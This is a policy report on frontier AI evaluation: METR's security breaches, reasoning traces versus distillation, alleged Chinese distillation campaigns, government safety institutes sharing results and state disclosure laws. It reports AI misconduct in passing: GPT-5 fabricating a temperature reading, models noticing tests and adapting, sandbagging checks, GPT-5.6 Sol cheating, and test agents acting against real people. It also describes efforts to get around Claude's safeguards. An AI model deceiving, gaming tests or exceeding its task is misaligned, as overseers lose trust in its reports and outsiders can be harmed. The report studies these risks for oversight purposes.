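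The researchers also feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. The three are in a dispute with their former employer, and nobody has published an independent measure of the effect. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who don't know what they did wrong may decide to tell assessors as little as possible. A list of approved contacts could reassure the people on it, but it also lets the company choose whom the assessors hear from.

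### Two attacks on METR

METR was holding several companies' secrets when attackers targeted it in March and May 2026. It sorts company data into four categories, from least to most sensitive. The first is what METR has already published, and the second is its access to public models and unpublished results from them. The third covers unreleased models and hidden reasoning, and the fourth includes architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR restricts the last two categories to a limited number of staff and believes the attackers did not access either (METR, 2026).

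In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the AI-written control software silently turned off the login check. An attacker asked an agent for its key to a developer's public models, then used it for three weeks. METR did not notice at first because it often had heavy usage. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free.

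In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive model outputs. The attackers probed this opening in passing, but METR found no sign that they worked out how to exploit it. An independent security researcher did, and told METR.

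This account comes from METR, although an outside security firm validated its findings on the March theft. METR shut down most of its public services during the May attack, and later hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Neither flaw gave access to METR's most sensitive information, but the misplaced model outputs show that sorting data by sensitivity protects the data only when staff store every file in the right place.

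### Sharing an evaluator or having one each

Suppose, again with invented figures, that any evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If four companies each use a different evaluator, the chance of at least one breach is about 8%, and each breach exposes one company. If they share an evaluator, the chance is 2%, but a breach exposes all four. The expected number of exposed companies is 0.08 a year in both cases. A shared evaluator is safer if it can afford better security than four smaller ones could, but more dangerous if holding four companies' secrets attracts better thieves. If those thieves raised the chance of a breach to 5%, the expected number would rise to 0.2. OpenAI's November agreements add risk in both ways, because four organisations will hold some of its secrets and one of them, METR, also holds Anthropic's.

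Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping less company data on their own systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside a company can give assessors deeper access under stronger security controls. Transluce's staff, for example, will use devices and workspace that OpenAI provides. A thief who broke into Transluce should then find fewer of OpenAI's files, but assessors could still remember a short algorithmic secret after they leave. They would also depend on equipment from the company they are checking.

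Separating the teams that work on different companies would reduce the risk further but lose some of the benefit of sharing an evaluator. METR could still ask every company the same questions and apply the same standard. But if nobody at METR could see both Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence, nobody there could notice that one had solved a safety problem the other still had. Staff who did see both would have to be careful even with their questions, because asking one company whether it had tried a certain method might lead it to guess that a rival had.

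Dependence on the companies is harder to reduce. METR uses company-provided access and computing credits for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a company that withdrew its support could disrupt more than the assessment of its own models. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company could still withdraw under a fixed schedule, but readers would notice the missing report.

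## Reasoning traces: evidence for evaluators, training data for rivals

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Companies often hide the raw traces from customers, but the four companies in METR's pilot let it read those of their best internal models. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how developers use traces for distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces questions, traces and answers for training a small "student". The same traces can therefore help an evaluator work out why a model did something and help a rival train another model to do it.

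### What the answer leaves out

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Apollo Research tested whether it would falsify records under pressure. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes a run in which GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature and made up a reading for a backup refrigerator that the task had never mentioned. Someone who saw only the report could not have told whether the wrong number was a mistake or a lie. In other runs, the reasoning trace included passages identifying the action as deceptive.

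Traces also let a company check for deception in ordinary use. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the traces of a large, representative set of conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% for the earlier o3 model. On a test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags may be lower in ordinary use if deception is rarer there. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that, across 24 test environments, monitors that read the traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

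A trace is useful evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. METR tested this by giving models problems they could not solve without a clue. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, the trace almost always showed that the model had used it. Traces are therefore more likely to expose complicated schemes than simple ones, which a model might carry out without writing anything down.

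### Hidden in one laboratory, published by another

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. The company said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the traces. Monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the traces to follow its policies, and it did not want to show customers traces that lacked this training. It acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected that customers had to pay for text they could not see.

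The argument about monitoring would hold even if OpenAI had no rivals. If customers could read the traces, the company would face pressure to make them polite, and a model trained to write polite traces might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. Researchers who want the raw text would not create that pressure, so the argument supports hiding traces from customers but not from researchers.

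In January 2025, four months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model with visible traces and downloadable weights. A developer who publishes weights cannot hide the traces, because anyone who runs the model can see everything it writes. Outsiders can also test such a model without permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and its evaluations of recent GPT and Claude models as partnerships.

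In September 2026, Anthropic still showed customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning traces and encrypted the raw text. OpenAI was still letting METR read raw traces in June.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, alleging in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies had gone through resellers. None of the three had replied publicly when the news site TechInformed reported the story. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

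By September it was accusing seven laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these totals for five of them:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected traces to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the replies |
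| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Much the same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Collected traces and had Claude clean them up |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Had Claude redo its own users' conversations |

SenseTime, the sixth, bought saved conversations from data vendors. The seventh, MiniMax, set up a reselling service through a shell company.

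These totals probably overstate how much training data the laboratories got. Moonshot, for example, used Claude partly to answer its own customers and saved only some of those exchanges for training. But the laboratories did put effort into getting traces. One sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests to find a way around Anthropic's protections. Most failed, but it used the few that worked in a larger campaign. If answers alone had been just as useful, the laboratory would have had little reason to do this.

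Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from connection records, shared infrastructure and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Outsiders cannot inspect those records, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it uses it to argue for limits on chip sales to China.

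Three US agencies supported the accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names five of the seven laboratories Anthropic accused and adds StepFun. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. But it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out.

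China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and four of the companies did not immediately comment. The commerce ministry also called the allegations groundless and argued that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies use too. The ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal way to train models but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Lichtenberg (2026) described the dispute as part of a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

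### How much a student learns without the traces

The best way to find out what hiding achieves is to train students with and without traces. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) did this for models that carry out tasks on websites:

| What the student learned from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Actions with full traces | 41.5% |
| Actions only | 33.6% |
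| Actions with traces cut off at 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Actions with traces cut off at 250 characters per block | 26.8% |
| A teacher that reasoned more but showed less of it | 24.4% |

Full traces helped, but the student that learned from actions alone still did about four-fifths as well. Incomplete traces were worse than none, possibly because the student learned to break off mid-thought. This suggests that summaries make poor training material, but the incomplete traces came from a teacher on a different setting, and the researchers only hypothesize that its visible text was more like a summary. A rival could also ignore the summaries and train on the rest.

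*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) found that student models can learn a good deal of reasoning without seeing the teacher's traces. Two small open models gained between 3.7 and 16.3 percentage points over their scores before distillation. These gains may not carry over to a company whose own models are already close to the best, because a small student has a lot to learn from a strong teacher.

The US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. *Stepwise-Querying* gives some reason to doubt that wrong answers would do much damage. Its student models learned more from all the teacher's work than from only the examples with correct final answers, and it cites earlier research in which traces with wrong answers were still useful. Deliberate errors might be more harmful than a teacher's natural ones, but they would also harm any honest customer the company wrongly suspected.

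A company could also show customers a rewritten trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) presents a method meant to keep the information a reader needs while making the text less useful for training. Even if this worked perfectly, a safety researcher would have to trust the company's rewriting, which could remove the passage that showed deception.

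The studies measure how much a student model improves, but not how much sooner a rival catches up. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also says a student can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to the student. That would make distillation a proliferation problem as well as a commercial one, but the September report gives no experimental details.

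The history doesn't settle how much hiding reasoning traces slows rivals either. If DeepSeek built R1 mostly on its own, hiding o1's traces made little difference. If it relied on American models, as the US agencies allege, hiding the traces did not prevent that, though visible traces might still have saved it some of those four months. The legal site Just Security puts the average Chinese lag at about seven months since 2023 and cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come so close with far less compute.

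### Traces for METR, extracts for the public

A company can let evaluators read reasoning traces without making them public, as OpenAI did for METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5. METR could read the traces in some of its tests. It wanted to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly so that it looks less capable. METR could not do this from scores alone, because a model that fails on purpose can give the same wrong answer as one that cannot do the task. It had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

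When METR's staff read traces themselves, they also found that GPT-5 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It correctly identified the METR task in one run but guessed wrong in others. This awareness makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Apollo found it too, and GPT-5 took covert actions less often in the runs where it appeared. OpenAI had capped the rate at which Apollo could read traces, which limits how many could leak through an evaluator.

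METR published its conclusions with a few short extracts. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what it had redacted: some longer extracts, details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, and context about an interim report. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

Fear of distillation does little to explain the removal of the longer extracts. Two public datasets that researchers use for distillation contain roughly 17,000 and 114,000 examples. If METR had published the traces of all 789 runs, they would have amounted to less than 5% of the smaller dataset. A small, well-chosen set can still be useful, so publishing all 789 traces might carry some risk, but a dozen extracts would teach a student model almost nothing. OpenAI may have had another reason, such as concern that long passages would show how it trains its models.

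The redacted checklist details matter more to a reader who wants to know whether the traces reflected GPT-5's actual reasoning. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. If that assurance was wrong, a trace with no sign of misalignment would be little evidence of safety, and METR could not check the assurance by reading the traces. Readers therefore had to trust both METR's reading of the traces and OpenAI's account of the training.

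OpenAI gave METR raw traces again for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the evaluation shows how much a result can depend on catching a model that cheats. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a person, and it estimated the length at which the model would succeed half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither number. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

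### Who pays for the secrecy

Hiding traces from ordinary customers is a reasonable precaution with a modest effect. Anthropic often cannot tell who is behind an account, so it can reliably protect only what it withholds from everyone. Uren describes resellers who offer Claude in China for 70% to 90% below the official price. They can afford this partly because they sell their customers' conversations to model developers. If traces were visible, those conversations would include them. Uren doubts that the US government can shut this market down.

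Hiding reasoning traces mainly hinders people who follow the rules. According to Anthropic, Alibaba sent Claude up to nearly 3 million requests a day and got traces despite the protections. A university researcher who keeps to the terms of service gets none, and so cannot check OpenAI's 2.1% figure or repeat METR's review. Researchers can study open models instead, but their findings may not apply to stronger models that other companies trained differently.

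Companies could let outsiders study raw reasoning traces without giving rivals much training data, because researchers need far fewer traces than distillers do. METR reached its view on sandbagging from 789 runs. A company could give vetted researchers a small quota of raw traces, much as OpenAI did for Apollo, and let them publish short extracts without asking permission. Resellers already recruit real people to pass identity checks, so the company would have to vet institutions as well as individuals. A rival that passed the vetting would get only a small quota, though it could combine several. This would slow rivals almost as much as the present policy does, and it would let scientists who disagree with METR check its interpretation.

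Even if more people could read a model's reasoning traces, they could not establish whether training had taught it to keep signs of misbehaviour out of them. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic began to give METR such access that autumn.

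## Government safety institutes sharing test results

The British and American government institutes that test advanced AI models can sometimes examine a model before its release, which few other governments can do. Both belong to an international network whose members have agreed to share findings "as appropriate". Much of the two institutes' information comes voluntarily from companies, and some of it could help someone misuse a model or catch up with its developer.

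### Two institutes and a network

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it studies what advanced AI can do and tests ways to reduce the risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But no law lets it require companies to provide their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

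In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

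The Biden administration created the American body as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for abilities that threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its mandate also includes assessing adversaries' models, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international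 standards.

CAISSI was weak in late 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its yearly budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money and attention. CAISSI still published guidance. NIST was taking public comments until February 2027 on its draft advice for measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people can do something with an AI system's help than without it.

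The two countries helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good testing practice.

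### A proposal for what to share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asks what the British and American institutes would gain or lose by sharing information with the other members. Sharing could help countries agree on standards, so that developers don't face conflicting demands or move to wherever the rules are weakest. It could also build trust between governments and save small institutes from repeating each other's work. The main risks are that companies stop cooperating and that leaks help rival states or criminals.

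Under Thurnherr's procedure, an institute first considers whether sharing an item would bring any of those benefits. If it would, the institute checks whether the item contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance research on more capable AI or endanger national security. The institute should share the item if both answers are no, keep it from the network if either is clearly yes, and decide case by case if the answers are unclear.

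| Information | What partners gain | What could go wrong | Thurnherr's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute; standards for testing; definitions of an AI incident; testing software | Faster growth and common terms | Very little | Share by default |
| Unfinished safety research | Less duplicated work | It may contain ideas that make AI more capable | Case by case |
| Forecasts of abilities and risks | Time to prepare | They may show criminals which models are worth breaking into | Case by case |
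| Test results, once the model is out | A common view of what models can do | Developers may object to the detail | Case by case |
| Detailed testing methods | More institutes can run the tests | They may teach misuse | Case by case |
| Test results before release; access to unreleased models; weights and algorithmic secrets | Early warning and independent tests | Rival companies and states may benefit | Keep from the network, perhaps share with a trusted ally |
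| Detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies | Time to prepare for misuse of a stolen model | They may show thieves where security is weak | Keep from the network, perhaps share with a trusted ally |

A test result can become less sensitive once the developer releases the model. Before release, sharing it gives rivals information they cannot find out for themselves. After release, any customer can run similar tests, so an institute reveals much less by confirming the result. But if institutes wait until release to share results, their partners learn of a danger no sooner than everyone else.

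Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and wants narrower categories, because the amount of detail often matters more than the subject. A short notice that someone has broken into an AI company could be safe to share even if the full report is not.

### Access that depends on goodwill

Companies give the institutes access, and the institutes decide what to tell the network. If an institute shares too much, a company can refuse to show it the next model. Thurnherr points out that an institute without legal powers is especially vulnerable to this, and may not even know what to ask for once a company stops volunteering information.

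Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other nine members has a 2% chance of leaking a sensitive result. The chance of at least one leak is then about 17%. If a leak would end a company's cooperation, sharing is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds about 17% of the value of the institute's future access to that company. Sharing one routine score almost certainly wouldn't meet that threshold, but sharing a warning of an imminent attack might. Telling a single ally carries only the 2% risk, which supports Thurnherr's preference for handling the most sensitive items between two countries.

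Governments, as well as companies, can withdraw a safety institute's access to models. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models, and the White House was soon reported to have asked them not to give such models to the British institute until US agencies had finished their own tests. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior official who gave the reason that "they're American companies". According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration then reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the British institute can no longer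 assume it will keep its privileged access.

Thurnherr had worried that an institute could lose companies' trust by telling its partners too much. In this case the British institute had apparently not leaked anything, and the companies' own government stepped in. Outsiders also could not look up the rules for American testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September.

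A law requiring companies to hand over models would make an institute less dependent on their goodwill, and Thurnherr expects the institute would then have less reason to fear offending them. It would still have to consider the harm a leak could do.

### Methods that teach both testing and misuse

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do. Testers may give the model tools, allow it many attempts, break a task into steps, train it further, or find wording that gets past its refusals. Without this work, a test measures only how the model behaves for an ordinary user. A determined attacker would try harder, so a test with weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

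If one institute tells another that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking problems, the second institute cannot tell whether better tools and more attempts would have raised this to 70%. To repeat the test exactly, it needs the problems, tools, settings and wording. But an attacker who obtained all this would have a tested method for getting the model to help with hacking. Thurnherr therefore puts detailed methods in the uncertain middle category, although they would greatly help other institutes run their own tests.

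Some parts of a testing method are safer to share than others, and the exact wording that gets past a model's refusals is the part most useful to an attacker. The British institute publishes Inspect, a program for running tests that several other national institutes use, but Inspect does not include the attack methods. An institute can also describe how many attempts it allowed, what kinds of tools the model had and how much effort the testers spent. A partner could then judge whether the test was serious, though it could not repeat it.

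Some techniques become safer to share over time. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can block a known technique, and the institutes can then discuss it more freely. Nobody can do this for a model with downloadable weights, because existing copies will stay as they are. Techniques that make a model better at long tasks in general also stay useful for longer, since they would work on the next model too. Thurnherr notes that safety research is often hard to separate from research on abilities.

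Partners can sometimes avoid the problem by writing their own tests for the same ability and comparing conclusions. If two teams using different methods both find that a model gives little help with biological weapons, this is better evidence than one test run twice, since a repeat would copy any mistake in the original. Thurnherr similarly warns that too much sharing could create a research "monoculture". However, separate tests cost more, and few of the network's members can afford many. If the two teams disagree, they may still have to show each other their methods.

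### What joint tests have published

In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They gave their findings to the developers first and published joint reports after the models came out. The American testers tried o1 on 40 publicly available hacking problems. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. They also reported getting past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using tricks that were already public.

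The institutes tested with public problems and public tricks, which let them publish meaningful results without giving attackers anything new. This also made the tests less informative, because a model may have seen the problems in training and an attacker may know better tricks.

For its first joint exercise, in 2024, the wider network chose even safer material. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on working in several languages and on whether it made up facts about a given text. Anyone could download that model, so no company had to share secrets with ten governments. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, including some tests of hacking. Harmless tasks are a good way to check whether two institutes measure the same thing, but they don't show whether the institutes would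 agree about a dangerous ability.

The institutes have shared roughly as Thurnherr recommends. Two close allies have tested unreleased models, and the whole network has tested downloadable ones.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the danger

A developer or a state can also learn from test results how far ahead or behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a model in which such knowledge can make a disaster more likely.

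Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

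Take two teams that know each other's capability, with *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.2. To overtake it, the other team would have to go below 0.1, so winning would be worth less than 0.1 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, which is exactly 0.1, so it has no reason to cut further. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which is better than the 0.15 it would get by losing. So the leader stays at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, for a lead of Δ, the leader's safety level is

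*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster falls to 20% with a lead of 0.4 and to zero with a lead of 0.5 or more. News of a large lead is therefore reassuring, but it is very dangerous for competitors to learn that the race is close.

An institute deciding whether to share cannot choose which news it will have. The model assumes that capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Solving it for two teams gives these average chances of disaster:

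| What the teams know | *e* = 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | *e* = 1, capabilities from 0 to 1 | *e* = 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman emphasise that ignorance is safest, as the top row shows. But a real developer tests its own models and so already knows its own capability. Sharing results moves it from the second row to the third, and the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are. With mild enmity, sharing lowers the risk, because a team that learns it is well behind would rather let a careful rival win than gamble. With total enmity, sharing makes no difference in the middle column but raises the risk in the last, where a lead of 1 already makes the leader perfectly safe. Learning of a bigger lead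 therefore brings no further benefit, while learning of a close race is still just as dangerous.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. In their model, too, information reduces the danger if rivals learn that they are far apart and increases it if they learn that they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is and how evenly matched the rivals are likely to be.

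Both models treat capability as a single number and assume that the teams already understand the danger. But a test for dangerous abilities can change what teams believe about the danger. A developer that learns that a rival's model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon may start to check its own model for the same ability. This is a reason to share findings about hazards even when it would be better not to share a ranking of overall capability.

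The British institute has published a measurement of the kind that is risky in these models. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. News of a shrinking lead could encourage both sides to hurry, but publication probably changed little here, because Chinese developers can test their own models and pay for access to American ones, and the American centre had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Chinese developers cannot easily measure the strength of unreleased American models.

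### What allies can share cheaply

Safety institutes can share results on released models with little risk if they give only scores and a general description of the test. Testing software, standards and results from harmless tasks also carry little risk. Sharing results on downloadable models does not threaten an institute's future access, but methods of bypassing those models' safeguards are still dangerous.

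It is reasonable to share detailed attack methods for closed models with a few trusted institutes after the developer has blocked them. Before that, a partner can usually learn enough from the conclusion and a description of the effort behind it. Sharing results on unreleased models with ten governments is risky because the results reveal a company's lead and plans, and a rival may learn from them that the race is close.

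Unfortunately, some of those results are the ones allies need most. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, governments want to repair their systems before it is released and attackers can use it. A score published a month later comes too late. A short warning that names the kind of system at risk, without the score or the method, would give an ally most of the benefit. It would still reveal that a strong model was coming, so it would have to go to few people, and Britain would have to rely on the United States to send it in time.

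## Disclosure laws and pledges that allow redaction

The British and American institutes rely on companies' goodwill, but some legislatures have begun to require disclosure while letting companies withhold some information. In January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became the first US state law to impose standard safety disclosures on developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

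### What California makes companies publish

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

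The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. Each company writes its own framework but has to follow it. If a large developer doesn't, the state Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The law does not specify how detailed these summaries must be.

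The legislature cites the California Report on Frontier AI Policy among its reasons for the law. Bommasani and colleagues argue there that publication helps consumers and policymakers make better-informed decisions and lets the public recognise the companies with the best safety practices. But they describe publication as only the start of transparency, and want independent ways to verify what companies publish. They also call the science of evaluating AI immature and say the thresholds for deciding who must disclose are often imperfect.

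According to a California Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to get yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits, but it does protect some whistleblowers.

### The redaction clause

A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also describe the character of the redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Readers may therefore learn less about why a passage is missing when the passage is more sensitive.

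Outsiders have trouble telling trade-secret redactions from public-safety ones because the same passage can qualify as both. For example, if a company finds a way to make its model much better at fixing failed biology experiments, both a rival selling AI to drug companies and someone trying to grow a dangerous virus would want to know how. SB 53 does not require the company to say which ground would have justified the redaction by itself.

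An official bound to secrecy could read the redacted passage and judge it, but SB 53 gives the state no right to obtain the unredacted text on request. The Attorney General could probably get it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. The requirement to keep the unredacted text for five years is still useful, because after a disaster investigators could compare what the company published with what it knew.

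Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Only staff with a specific need may read these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Because the developer writes the summaries, they don't help the state check the company's redactions.

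An employee who has read the whole document could do that better. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Such an employee could report that a redaction wasn't necessary. The law does not list outside evaluators among the people staff may tell, so it offers no clear protection to an employee in a dispute like the one over OpenAI researchers' contacts with METR.

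The clause also applies only to documents that SB 53 requires a developer to publish. It did not require Anthropic to explain redactions in the November report on the company, because METR wrote that report. Nor does the clause cover a fact that a company never puts into a summary. Nothing in Anthropic's August report, for example, showed that a caveat was missing. For such omissions, readers have to rely on the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

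### New York's stricter draft

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. That version would have required a yearly independent audit and publication of a redacted audit report, and it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it would also have let the Attorney General see a company's unredacted safety protocol.

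Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers amend the act, and the final version of March 2026 dropped all three provisions. Cooley notes that it also dropped a section protecting whistleblowers. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word.

New York does have a stronger regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already handles cyber incident reports, will collect fees from large developers to cover its costs. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office can also consider rules that require more reporting or publication, and the act lists sending companies' frameworks to the office as a possible subject. The office might be able to restore some access to unredacted text without a new law, though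 the act doesn't say whether it could demand frameworks without redactions.
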